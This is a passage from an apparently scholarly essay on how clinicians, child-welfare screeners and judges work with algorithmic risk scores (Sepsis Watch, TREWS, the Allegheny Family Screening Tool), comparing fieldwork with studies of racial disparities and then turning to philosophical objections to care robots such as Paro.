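At the 60 percent threshold, about one in five flagged patients had sepsis, so most calls about red patients would be false alarms. After its experience with the pop-ups, the team wanted a person to screen the alerts. It also wanted someone to track treatment, because clinicians thought most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missing the diagnosis.

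This route reversed the usual chain of command. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes a nurse's reaction when she learned she would be phoning attending physicians: "Are you kidding me?" She would be calling a senior doctor she might never have met, about a patient she had not seen, because of a score neither of them could explain. The protocol gave her a new duty to speak up but did not allow her to diagnose or treat anyone.

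Physicians still made the final decision but had less control over what they paid attention to. The hospital's leaders saw the statistics and considered sepsis a priority. But many doctors in the emergency department were busy treating patients with broken bones or severe mental illness, and some found the calls a nuisance.

### What repair work is

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society. In their 2020 report, *Repairing Innovation*, they call what the nurses did repair work, meaning work to restore the relations and routines that a new system has disrupted. The app ran as intended, but its arrival upset expectations about who tells whom what to do.

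Other scholars use "repair" more broadly. Jackson (2013), in *Rethinking Repair*, had already urged people who study technology to begin with breakdown instead of innovation. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, include fixes to the software itself, which companies often release half-finished. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates repair work from three things that happen alongside it:

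- Training teaches people to operate the system. Duke's staff gave nurses one-to-one sessions on the app during its first two weeks, but these could not give a nurse a working relationship with a physician she had never met.
- Maintenance keeps the technology running. The developers watched the model's output on a 55-inch monitor in their office and kept the system available 99.34 percent of the time.
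- A workaround, such as tapping "taken" before giving a tablet, gets past the system's procedure but does nothing to mend working relations.

An act can be both a workaround and repair work. If a nurse is supposed to phone a physician at once but waits until the physician is less busy, she departs from the procedure to preserve the working relationship that the procedure depends on.

### How researchers studied it

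Elish began her research while Duke was still developing the tool. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. Her research with Watkins lasted two years. Sendak and colleagues, including Elish, report 27 on-site interviews and more than 30 hours of observation during the project. The observation time is less than many nurses work in a week, so the ethnography depended heavily on what people told her.

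The third study consisted only of interviews. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019, for an average of 35 minutes each. Four of the fifteen had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and several co-authors were named inventors of the model. Sandhu acknowledges that including those four may have made the findings more favourable. The article still includes some blunt complaints from physicians, which are more credible because the study had so many ties to the tool.

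### What the nurses did

The nurses worked out most of their methods themselves. They avoided calling just before a shift change and grouped patients by area of the emergency department so one call could cover several. Some began calls by asking whether it was a good time.

The nurses also chose their words carefully. One told Sandhu that she would introduce herself, mention the patient's cough and the tests the physician had already ordered, and then ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details showed that she had read the patient's chart, and the question left the diagnosis to the physician. The design team had not asked nurses to read charts before calling. They started because physicians asked questions that nurses could not answer from the app.

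These were value negotiations because the nurses had to settle what they owed to a patient who might be getting worse and to a physician who might be resuscitating someone else. Their solutions could delay care. Hao reports that the head nurses decided on a single daily call to discuss several high-risk patients. Taken literally, that could leave a patient waiting most of a day with a disease that develops in hours. Sandhu's interviewees describe grouping patients but mention no daily limit, so practice was probably more flexible. But Sandhu found that nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before calling, even though the model predicted well within the first hour of a patient's arrival. Sandhu regards these delays as a safety problem that training or a better workflow should address.

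Repair can also restore a hierarchy that needed to change. One nurse said she did not argue when a physician was not worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Another thought it "wouldn't go down too well" if she urged a physician she did not know to start antibiotics. Their deference made the calls easier to accept, and it was often medically reasonable, since most red alerts were false alarms. But a hospital that wants nurses to speak up may have wanted them to defer less. None of the three studies counted how often a nurse deferred to a physician and the patient then got worse.

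Data & Society considers this work crucial and argues that hospitals should value it, because accounts of innovation usually credit the people who build the model. Not all the nurses felt burdened. Several took pride in the role, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on her unit. After hearing from the nurses and physicians, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call about a patient if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

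### Did doctors need an explanation?

Much of the analytical work on medical AI had assumed that doctors would trust a model only if they could understand how it produced its results. A US government research strategy stated that "truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI". Sendak and colleagues point out that this view assumes clinicians have the technical knowledge to examine a model, want to spend time doing so, and need to know how information is produced before they can use it. Yet doctors rely every day on laboratory tests whose workings they could not describe.

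The developers therefore looked for other ways to earn trust. They tested the model on Duke's own patients, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and gave users a one-page sheet, based on a drug label, that explained when not to use the model. They also pre-registered a clinical trial and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

The fieldwork supports them up to a point. Nurses told Sandhu they came to trust the model after seeing it correctly identify patients with sepsis. Physicians trusted it less, and some wanted to know why it had flagged a patient. One had noticed that a call came about an hour after each order for blood cultures. If the orders were triggering the calls, the model was partly alerting physicians to sepsis they already suspected.

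Staff also invented explanations. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 Wired article, one nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Sendak found this concerning, and his team changed its training and documentation in response to nurses' feedback.

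Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output need not be explainable, but that clinical decisions still need reasons, and someone has to connect the two. At Duke, the nurse did this by reading the chart. But her reasons for worrying about a patient may have been unrelated to the model's calculation. A physician who heard about a cough and an abnormal test could easily have assumed that these had triggered the alert.

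This changes an empirical assumption about what leads clinicians to use a model. It leaves open whether people are owed an explanation of a decision that affects them, since none of the three studies interviewed patients. Sepsis is also an unusually favourable case for a risk score that gives no reason, because its treatment does not depend on how it developed. Elish gives the contrasting example of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood and treatment depends on the cause. Such a score would be much less useful there.

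### An alert that waits for symptoms

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also detects sepsis, showed its warnings to clinicians directly in the electronic record, without a dedicated nurse to deliver them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews held between October 2018 and April 2019 with 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital.

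Clinicians did not see their limited understanding of the model as a barrier, which the researchers had not expected. Some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the previous system had. Clinicians learned when to rely on the model from experience, colleagues and published evaluations. They also thought seeing the patient gave them information the software lacked, and they used their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

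A physician who sees a patient with stable vital signs may reject a prediction that the patient is about to become ill. Duke's nurses faced this problem on the telephone. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers dealt with it in advance by delaying each alert until the patient showed an indicator of organ dysfunction. This gave physicians something to check, but they lost some of the early warning that prediction was supposed to provide.

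Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 percent of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues note that users of most systems respond to only 6 to 45 percent of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The TREWS figures show that clinicians engaged with the system, but they come from a larger evaluation, not from the interviews. The interviews covered one hospital where adoption was high, so they provide little evidence about clinicians who ignore such systems.

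### Eye screening in Thailand

Duke had staff to handle the difficulties its system caused. Clinics in Thailand that tried Google's eye-screening system had far fewer, and some of the burden fell on patients. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. Nurses took the photographs, which normally went to specialists who could take weeks to reply. The software was meant to give an answer within minutes.

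Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics for a study published in 2020. The algorithm had been about 90 percent accurate in earlier tests, but the Wired article reports that in the clinics the system rejected more than 20 percent of the images because of problems such as variable lighting. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) traces this to training on high-quality images unlike those from a busy clinic.

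The protocol sent patients to a specialist elsewhere if their photographs were rejected as too poor to judge, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost wages for someone with healthy eyes. Beede and colleagues found that nurses retook photographs, and that some discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to cause needless hardship. Rejecting poor photographs is a precaution that a designer thinking about the risk of a wrong diagnosis would probably recommend. However, the designers had counted a rejected image as the absence of a result, even though the rejection had consequences for the patient.

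*AI in the "Real World"* argues that studying the clinics' existing workflow before deployment would have prevented these oversights. Such a study would probably have revealed the dim rooms. But nurses were reluctant to enrol patients because of a referral rule introduced with the trial, and researchers might not have discovered that reluctance until someone had to tell a patient to travel.

### Who takes the blame

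Elish is also known for the idea of the moral crumple zone, in which a person absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but years of flying with automation had left them little practice in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude.

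Some of the conditions for this existed at Duke. The information sheet said that users were expected to combine the model's output with other information and decide for themselves. Physicians would therefore be responsible both for ignoring a true warning and for acting on a false one. A nurse told Sandhu that early in the project, physicians asked whether the calls were a "lawsuit type of thing", because they feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), an interview study with six clinicians at another hospital with a sepsis system, notes that only the human expert is held accountable for a wrong diagnosis.

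But fear of blame is weaker evidence than actual blame, and none of these studies follows a missed case through a hospital inquiry or a court. The physicians also had control, since they could examine the patient and order more tests, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for their decisions. The rapid response nurse fits Elish's description better. If she delayed a call and the patient died, an inquiry would find her name beside the alert, even though she could not see the patient or order treatment.

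Duke took some steps to prevent this. The developers' motto was "we built it, we own it", and an outside board monitored the system's safety. The hospital evidence therefore shows how a moral crumple zone could form around a clinical alert, but not that one did. To find out, a researcher would need access to incident reviews, which hospitals and their lawyers guard closely.

### Whether patients lived longer

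Interviews and observation cannot show whether an alert saves lives. Elish reports that Duke's team deliberately aimed to manage sepsis better and did not promise lower mortality. Hao writes that the tool dramatically reduced deaths, but her evidence is anecdotal and comes from managers and clinicians. People who work hard to make a system succeed are poorly placed to judge whether it reduced deaths, and deaths on a ward vary for many other reasons.

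Quantitative studies of other systems are more informative. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an evaluation of TREWS at five hospitals. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed shifts, or to patients whose condition is easiest to recognise and treat. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) covers a system at the University of California San Diego, where mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms. That study compared mortality before and after the hospital introduced the software, so other changes in care could have contributed.

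Fieldwork can still suggest what a trial should compare. Royer (2020), summarizing the Duke report in *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis rather than because of the app's alerts. One physician told Sandhu that the nurses' calls made him or her more vigilant even between calls. If researchers simply compared Sepsis Watch with ordinary care, they would attribute any benefit of the calls to the model. They could separate the two effects by having nurses make the same number of calls in both groups, using the model in one and a simple score in the other.

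### Alerts and staffing in 2026

Other hospitals also have staff check alerts before they reach the ward. At WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania, remote nurses assess each sepsis alert before contacting the clinical team (AHRQ PSNet, *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis*, 2023). The trade publication Infection Control Today reported in July 2026 that the greatest opportunity in sepsis detection was to connect it to timely treatment, and that too many low-yield alerts erode clinicians' trust.

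Researchers have begun to include the intermediary's limits in their calculations. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, published in April 2026, evaluates a workflow that the New York hospital system NYP was considering. The paper assumes that one physician assistant covers about 200 patients in an eight-hour shift, less than two and a half minutes each if divided equally, and can check on only some of them. The analysis therefore focuses on how many patients who need treatment will start it during the shift, which depends on the physician assistant's time as well as the model's accuracy.

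Some teams now study a ward before designing anything for it. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), two researchers joined six critical care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and asked about the day's hardest cases before showing clinicians any AI-based information. This can show where doctors are uncertain, but not what routines people will invent once an alert exists. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026), based partly on fieldwork in a preventive care programme, argues that earlier theories attributed such challenges to design and neglected how users' actions may contribute. Duke's nurses also fit this account, because they waited for fuller records and so helped create the delays that Sandhu wanted to remove.

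Staffing determines whether anyone has time for repair work. In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses in New York City were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. Scientific American reported complaints that some of the city's largest private hospital systems were spending heavily on executives and AI projects while their units were short of nurses. Sepsis Watch relied on experienced nurses who had time to read a chart before each call, and Duke created a full-time post to help staff adapt to the system. A hospital that bought a similar system to employ fewer nurses would be cutting the kind of staff who made Duke's alerts usable.

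## Child welfare and courts: when workers override a risk score

Duke's nurses took a risk score to a doctor, who decided what to do. At a child abuse hotline, the workers who see the score also decide whether to act on it, usually without meeting the family. They may send an investigator to a home where nothing is wrong if they follow a score that is too high, or leave a child in danger if they dismiss a high score that is accurate.

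Discretion is the room a worker has to depart from a rule or a score on the facts of a case. Suppose a family gets a high score mainly because of the father's record. The supervisor knows that he is in jail and has no contact with the child, so she decides against an investigation. She has used her discretion, but the same decision could have come from something else:

- Error: he came home last week, and she hasn't checked.
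- Bias: she would have sent an investigator if the family had been of another race.
- Resistance: she objects to the tool and would have gone against any high score.

All of these leave the same entry in the computer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what the supervisor knew, how she decides similar cases and whether a score ever changes her mind. A worker who agrees with a score is also using discretion if she has considered whether it fits the case.

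### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the law defines it. For the rest, mostly reports of neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family for investigation or "screen out" the report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the tool, explained the process in an April 2024 review of the research:

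1. A call screener takes the report, identifies the people involved and looks up their records in county databases.
2. She runs the tool. For each child, it estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. It uses records on everyone in the report, including earlier reports and criminal cases, but not race.
3. She sees one score from 1 to 20, for the child at highest risk. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, she sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software presets the decision to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and no child is under seven, it presets the opposite.
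4. She makes a recommendation, and her supervisor decides. Only the supervisor can override the high-risk protocol, and she has to give her reasons in writing.

The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. The first version of the tool, which the county replaced in November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

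### What the call screeners did with the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors through contextual inquiry and interviews. They spent about 37.5 hours on this over two visits within two weeks in July 2021. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Because they observed few scored decisions, many of the findings depend on what workers said.

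Workers knew things about families that the score did not reflect. Each new report can raise a family's score, but screeners sometimes concluded from their phone calls that separated parents were filing "retaliation reports" against each other out of spite. One screener disregarded a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life. In another case, workers ordered an investigation despite a low score because a relative who might be dangerous was visiting the child.

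Workers also acted on beliefs about how the tool worked that they had mostly formed themselves. The county publishes documentation about the model but deliberately told screeners little, to keep them from adjusting their entries to get the score they wanted. Screeners learned a good deal by betting on what a score would be and rerunning cases with one family member left out, but some of their conclusions were wrong. Many thought that every extra person on a report raised the score. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but extra children lower it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed.

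The secrecy may also have failed to achieve its purpose. One worker said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that would raise the score unfairly. This resembles Dina's early "taken" entry in the care home, because in both cases someone who expects the system to produce a wrong result changes what they record.

Some workers followed scores they disagreed with. An analytics team met every month to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol, and several workers felt there was an unspoken limit. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The designers had meant the written reasons for overrides to make people reflect, but workers found them tedious, and those who used the form to question a score said they were usually told why the score was right. The written reasons would also identify the supervisor if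 a child came to harm after an override, so they could help create a moral crumple zone. Caseworkers who had to carry out the extra investigations, and could not see the scores behind them, put pressure on staff to override.

One screener said in an interview that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener saw a high score and switched from screening a family out to screening it in, explaining, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough to trigger the protocol. Interviews alone would have suggested that this screener decided independently of the tool. In the terms used earlier, the screener was complying with the tool rather than negotiating values.

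Finally, screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, so they asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and sheets on the beds, while the tool predicted outcomes over two years. The county had chosen that period to make screeners think further ahead. Some workers accepted this in principle but did not know how to combine long-term risk with immediate safety, while others thought long-term risk was not their job. One also thought the prediction was circular, since a family that the agency investigates is more likely to lose a child because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

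The same screener found the score useful for reports of a dirty house, where it was hard to tell whether the house endangered the child or only fell short of the screener's own standards of housekeeping. Here one person was negotiating values alone, deciding what protecting a child requires and using the score to check for personal bias.

For a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues discussed ten possible changes to the tool with 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors. The workers liked changes that would help them understand the score better, give them more control over it, and let them give feedback. They were uncomfortable comparing a family to similar past cases. A redesign can't easily remove this discomfort, because the model's predictions depend on past cases.

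### More accurate at what?

In the county's official ethical analysis, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill argued that the tool was more accurate than any alternative, and that it was hard to see an ethical objection to using the most accurate instrument. Their argument was analytical but depended on the empirical claim about accuracy. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) tested that claim in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, using records from August 2016 to May 2018. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, while workers using it were right for 46.5 percent.

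The study counts a decision to investigate as right if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. If a supervisor screens out a retaliation report and the angry parent calls again six weeks later, the study counts her decision as a mistake. It also counts an investigation as a mistake if the family gets help and the child stays safely at home. The estimate for the tool alone has another weakness, because nobody knows what would have happened to families if the county had decided differently.

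Dare and Gambrill's moral premise still holds, since it would be odd to prefer a less accurate instrument for the same job. But the fieldwork showed that the workers were trying to do a different job from the tool's, and nobody has measured how well they do it. The tool's predictions are still relevant to child safety. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking higher scores to higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries, an outcome that does not depend on the agency's own decisions.

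During the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and screeners' responses to them provided some evidence that workers' judgement added something. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens. The screeners were evidently using other information. But the fault affected a small fraction of reports, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so it was a mild test of their judgement.

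The previous sections suggested that an experienced worker's solution is good evidence of what is right if she has seen its results and heard from everyone affected. Call screeners seldom meet either condition, because they usually don't learn what happened to a family and may hear only from the person making the complaint. Their overrides are good evidence of what the tool leaves out, but much weaker evidence that their decisions were right.

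### Did the tool widen the racial gap or narrow it?

About half of the reports that staff can screen out involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of the population is Black. Critics feared that a model built on such records would make the inequality worse.

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and the county had investigated every family scoring 15 or more. The tool would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Workers using the tool screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children. They investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than the tool would have, which reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 9. The tool's gap is among its widest at a cut-off of 15, but the workers' gap was narrower than the tool's at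 every cut-off from 10 upwards.

In interviews, seven workers said they did not decide on the basis of race. Five screeners said they considered it, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One of them was handling a report about a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals. A dentist had known for years that the boy was missing appointments but had not reported him, and the screener thought this was because the boy was white. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible but uncertain, because the interviews took place three years after the period in the data and the workers had seen the figures before they discussed how they tried to be fair.

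Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan analysed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see what changed when the county introduced the tool (*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, accepted in May 2026). Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The gap was 3.3 points smaller afterwards. They dismiss the comparison by Cheng and colleagues as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

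One paper seems to credit the workers and the other the tool, but they start from different baselines:

| Who decides | Racial gap in Cheng and colleagues (points) | Racial gap in Rittenhouse and colleagues (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 | Not estimated |
| Workers with the tool | 9 | 7.6 |

Cheng and colleagues found that workers improved on the tool by 11 points (from 20 to 9). Rittenhouse and colleagues found that workers with the tool improved on workers without it by 3.3 points (from 10.9 to 7.6). Both results can be true because they are different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' figures also show a fall of 2.3 points after the tool was introduced, though they doubt that the fall can be attributed to the tool. The remaining differences are unsurprising, since one team counted children and the other counted reports,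 over different years.

A tool with a wider racial gap than the workers could still narrow theirs. In an invented example, 50 of 100 Black families and 30 of 100 white families have high scores. Before the tool, workers investigate 70 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 50 percent of the high-scoring white families and 30 percent of everyone else. With the tool, the high-risk protocol leads them to investigate 80 percent of high-scoring families of either race, and they treat everyone else as before. If workers followed the tool alone, they would investigate all the high-scoring families and nobody else.

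| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 21 = 36 | 14 |
| The tool alone | 50 + 0 = 50 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 40 + 15 = 55 | 24 + 21 = 45 | 10 |

In each sum, the first number is for high-scoring families and the second is for the rest. The protocol narrows the gap because workers now treat high-scoring families alike. The gap stays below 20 because workers still make exceptions in both directions.

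Something like this probably happened in Allegheny County. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. That reduction lasted, while the overall gap narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly reopened. The improvement was therefore greatest where workers had least discretion. Supervisors told Kawakami's team that they sometimes went against their own judgement in these same cases, so the pressure they resented may have helped to make decisions more equal, though nobody has tested that directly.

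A narrower racial gap also doesn't show whether more or fewer families are being investigated. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the screen-in rate rose for both groups after the tool was introduced, by 9.3 percentage points for Black children and 11.6 for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, the rate fell by about 4 points for reports involving Black children and hardly changed for white children. The studies cover different years and use different units, which may explain the discrepancy.

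### How far to trust the before-and-after result

A comparison over time assumes that nothing else changed the racial gap when the tool arrived. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign that the gap was already closing. For removals from home, they could also make a stronger comparison with abuse reports, which the county must always investigate and which the tool plays no part in screening. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level.

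They also argue that decisions improved for both races. Among all reports about white children, the share that staff screened out and that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent. For Black children, it fell from 3.02 to 2.70 percent. These figures treat removal as the sign of a missed case, a measure the screeners distrusted. Among families with the highest scores, more investigations ended without a removal than before. That could mean that more families faced needless intrusion, or that families got help in time.

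The best evidence on cause comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills let workers see a similar tool's score for some reports but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced children's hospital treatment for injuries and racial disparities in contact with the agency. The pattern suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. Allegheny's workers said they made decisions by focusing on such details. But only 4 percent of the children in contact with the Larimer agency were Black, and the trial tested a score without a preset decision.

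Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan built the Allegheny tool under contract to the county, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data consultancy. Katherine Rittenhouse declares no such tie. The same ten outside researchers wrote both the field study and the disparity study. The county gave them access and data, but they analysed the results independently. Because one team wrote both studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

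The county has the most obvious stake in the tool, and it wrote in its 2024 review that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The review puts the reduction at 83 percent for the highest-risk reports, a figure from a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, but the published paper gives 65 percent. The review reports the screeners' complaints fairly. The county promised training on how the model works and planned to give screeners feedback on their overrides, which could help them learn or add to the pressure to agree with the model.

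### The families

Parents do not use the tool, but they have the most to lose from it. In the main study of their views, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Co-author Alexandra Chouldechova had earlier written about the Allegheny tool with Vaithianathan. According to the county's summary, participants were mostly negative about predictive models, which they thought extended surveillance and perpetuated racism. They thought the money would do more good if it went to families, and they wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools.

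The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the tool widens those gaps. But a mother could accept every figure in the county's review and still object to the county searching her mental health records because a neighbour phoned, or still say she would rather have had help with the rent.

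Discussion groups have limits too, because they record what people think about prediction in general and a few articulate participants can dominate. An ethnographer who spent time with families during and after an investigation could find out whether parents stop seeking treatment because it leaves a record. If they do, the tool would be discouraging treatment that protects children, and neither the screeners nor the county's data would show it.

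### Courts that sidestepped the score

Criminal courts in the United States also use risk scores, typically to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. For *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin did fieldwork in courts and online newsrooms. She used the term "decoupling" for the gap she found between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what they did. Legal professionals limited the scores' effect on their work by dragging their feet, manipulating the inputs or openly criticising the tools.

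Much of this is resistance rather than discretion, because a judge who never looks at the score cannot be overriding it based on the facts of a case. Allegheny's screeners also criticised their tool and sometimes adjusted what they entered, but they could not easily ignore it, because the software preset some decisions and an analytics team counted the overrides. A score's influence therefore depends partly on who checks whether people use it, and judges are used to deciding without a supervisor's approval.

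Judges do not always make fairer decisions when they override risk scores. Cheng and colleagues describe a study of bail hearings by the economist Alex Albright, in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges' overrides for certain defendants left bail decisions more racially unequal than either the recommendations or judges' earlier decisions. Overrides had the opposite effect in Allegheny County, so keeping a person in charge will not necessarily correct a biased tool.

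### What a definition of fairness leaves out

The Allegheny studies use several definitions of a fair risk score. Statistical parity requires equal rates of investigation for each group, and the gaps in the tables above show how far those rates differ. Another definition requires equal accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's accuracy differed by 13.5 points between Black and white children, while the workers' accuracy differed by 5.4 points. A third definition requires equal treatment of children who face equal danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the gap by this definition fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool was introduced to between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards.

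People need analytical argument to choose among these. If poverty exposes more Black children to harm, for example, investigating families of every race at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected. Fieldwork in the hotline office could not settle whether protecting them matters more than intruding equally on families of different races.

But anyone who compared the definitions using only the county's data would have seen each child's score, the decision made and whether the child was later removed from home. They would not have known that some repeat reports came from feuding parents, that a dentist had failed to report a white boy, or that a supervisor had ordered an investigation she thought unnecessary. Each of these facts affects how the data should be interpreted. The third definition, for instance, uses removal from home to identify children in danger, so any bias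 in removal decisions carries over into it.

The right baseline also depends on what a county is deciding. A county deciding whether to buy a tool should compare how its workers would decide with and without it, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical comparison matters if a county might let the tool decide alone to save money, as some critics fear. Neither comparison can explain why a supervisor overrides a score. Researchers also cannot learn how often such overrides help by watching 13 workers.

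All three definitions also leave open whether an investigation is good for a family. According to the tool's documentation, an investigation can do harm but may also be the way to get better services. If investigations mostly do harm, Black families still bear more of that harm than white families, but if investigations mostly bring help, white families get too little of it.

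## Care robots: testing the charges of deception and coldness

Care robots work directly with older people, lifting them, leading their exercises or sitting in their laps, whereas Sepsis Watch and the Allegheny tool give staff a number to act on. Philosophers objected to such robots before many care homes had tried one. Their best-known objection depends partly on claims about residents and staff that field researchers have since been able to examine.

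### The argument from deception

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, considered robots as servants, cleaners, monitors and companions. They were most critical of companions. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone.
2. Anyone who feels cared for by a robot is therefore mistaken about it.
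3. This mistake harms her, even if it makes her happier.
4. It is wrong to set out to deceive people, even for their own benefit, and especially when the deception harms them.
5. It is therefore wrong to use robots to provide companionship or emotional care.

The claim that robots cannot care is partly about facts and partly about what caring means. The Sparrows think caring includes responses such as taking someone's hand or crying with her, which make sense only from a creature that shares her frailty. They would not object to a robot with genuine feelings, but they think such a robot is very unlikely.

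The claim that residents are mistaken is factual, while the other two premises are moral. To show that the mistake does harm, the Sparrows borrow Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people the illusion of a better life. Most of us would refuse to enter it, they say, because we want to be loved and not merely to believe that we are. They also make the Kantian objection that deceiving people treats them as objects to manage, even when the aim is their happiness.

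The argument also depends on an unstated factual premise, that whoever provides the robot intends to fool the resident. A nurse who says "This is a robot, would you like to hold it?" is not trying to fool the resident.

The Sparrows accept that people might enjoy a robot without being fooled. They expect this pleasure to be small and brief, and compare it to having an interesting view from the window.

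Their second argument was about human contact and did not depend on deception. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows predicted that managers would use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intended. For many frail people, the only regular company is the people who lift them, wash them or clean their rooms. When a resident tells the cleaner where she wants her chair, another person takes her wishes seriously, which an obedient machine would not do. Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, replied that this was a slippery-slope argument and that critics had not shown how likely the predicted outcome was.

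### Do residents think the seal is alive?

Much of the fieldwork on companion robots concerns Paro, a furry robotic baby seal that moves in response to touch and sound. Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2013), in *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, observed it for three months in an American nursing home. Two or three times a week, they put it on a table in the lobby or activity area for an hour and let people do as they liked.

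Most people ignored Paro. Of the 47 people present at an average session, about nine looked at it and three petted it. Hardly anyone picked it up. Many residents had poor sight or hearing, and one woman walked past it for weeks before she noticed it. Some people took it for a stuffed toy until it moved. These figures give some support to the Sparrows' doubt that robot pets could hold anyone's interest for long.

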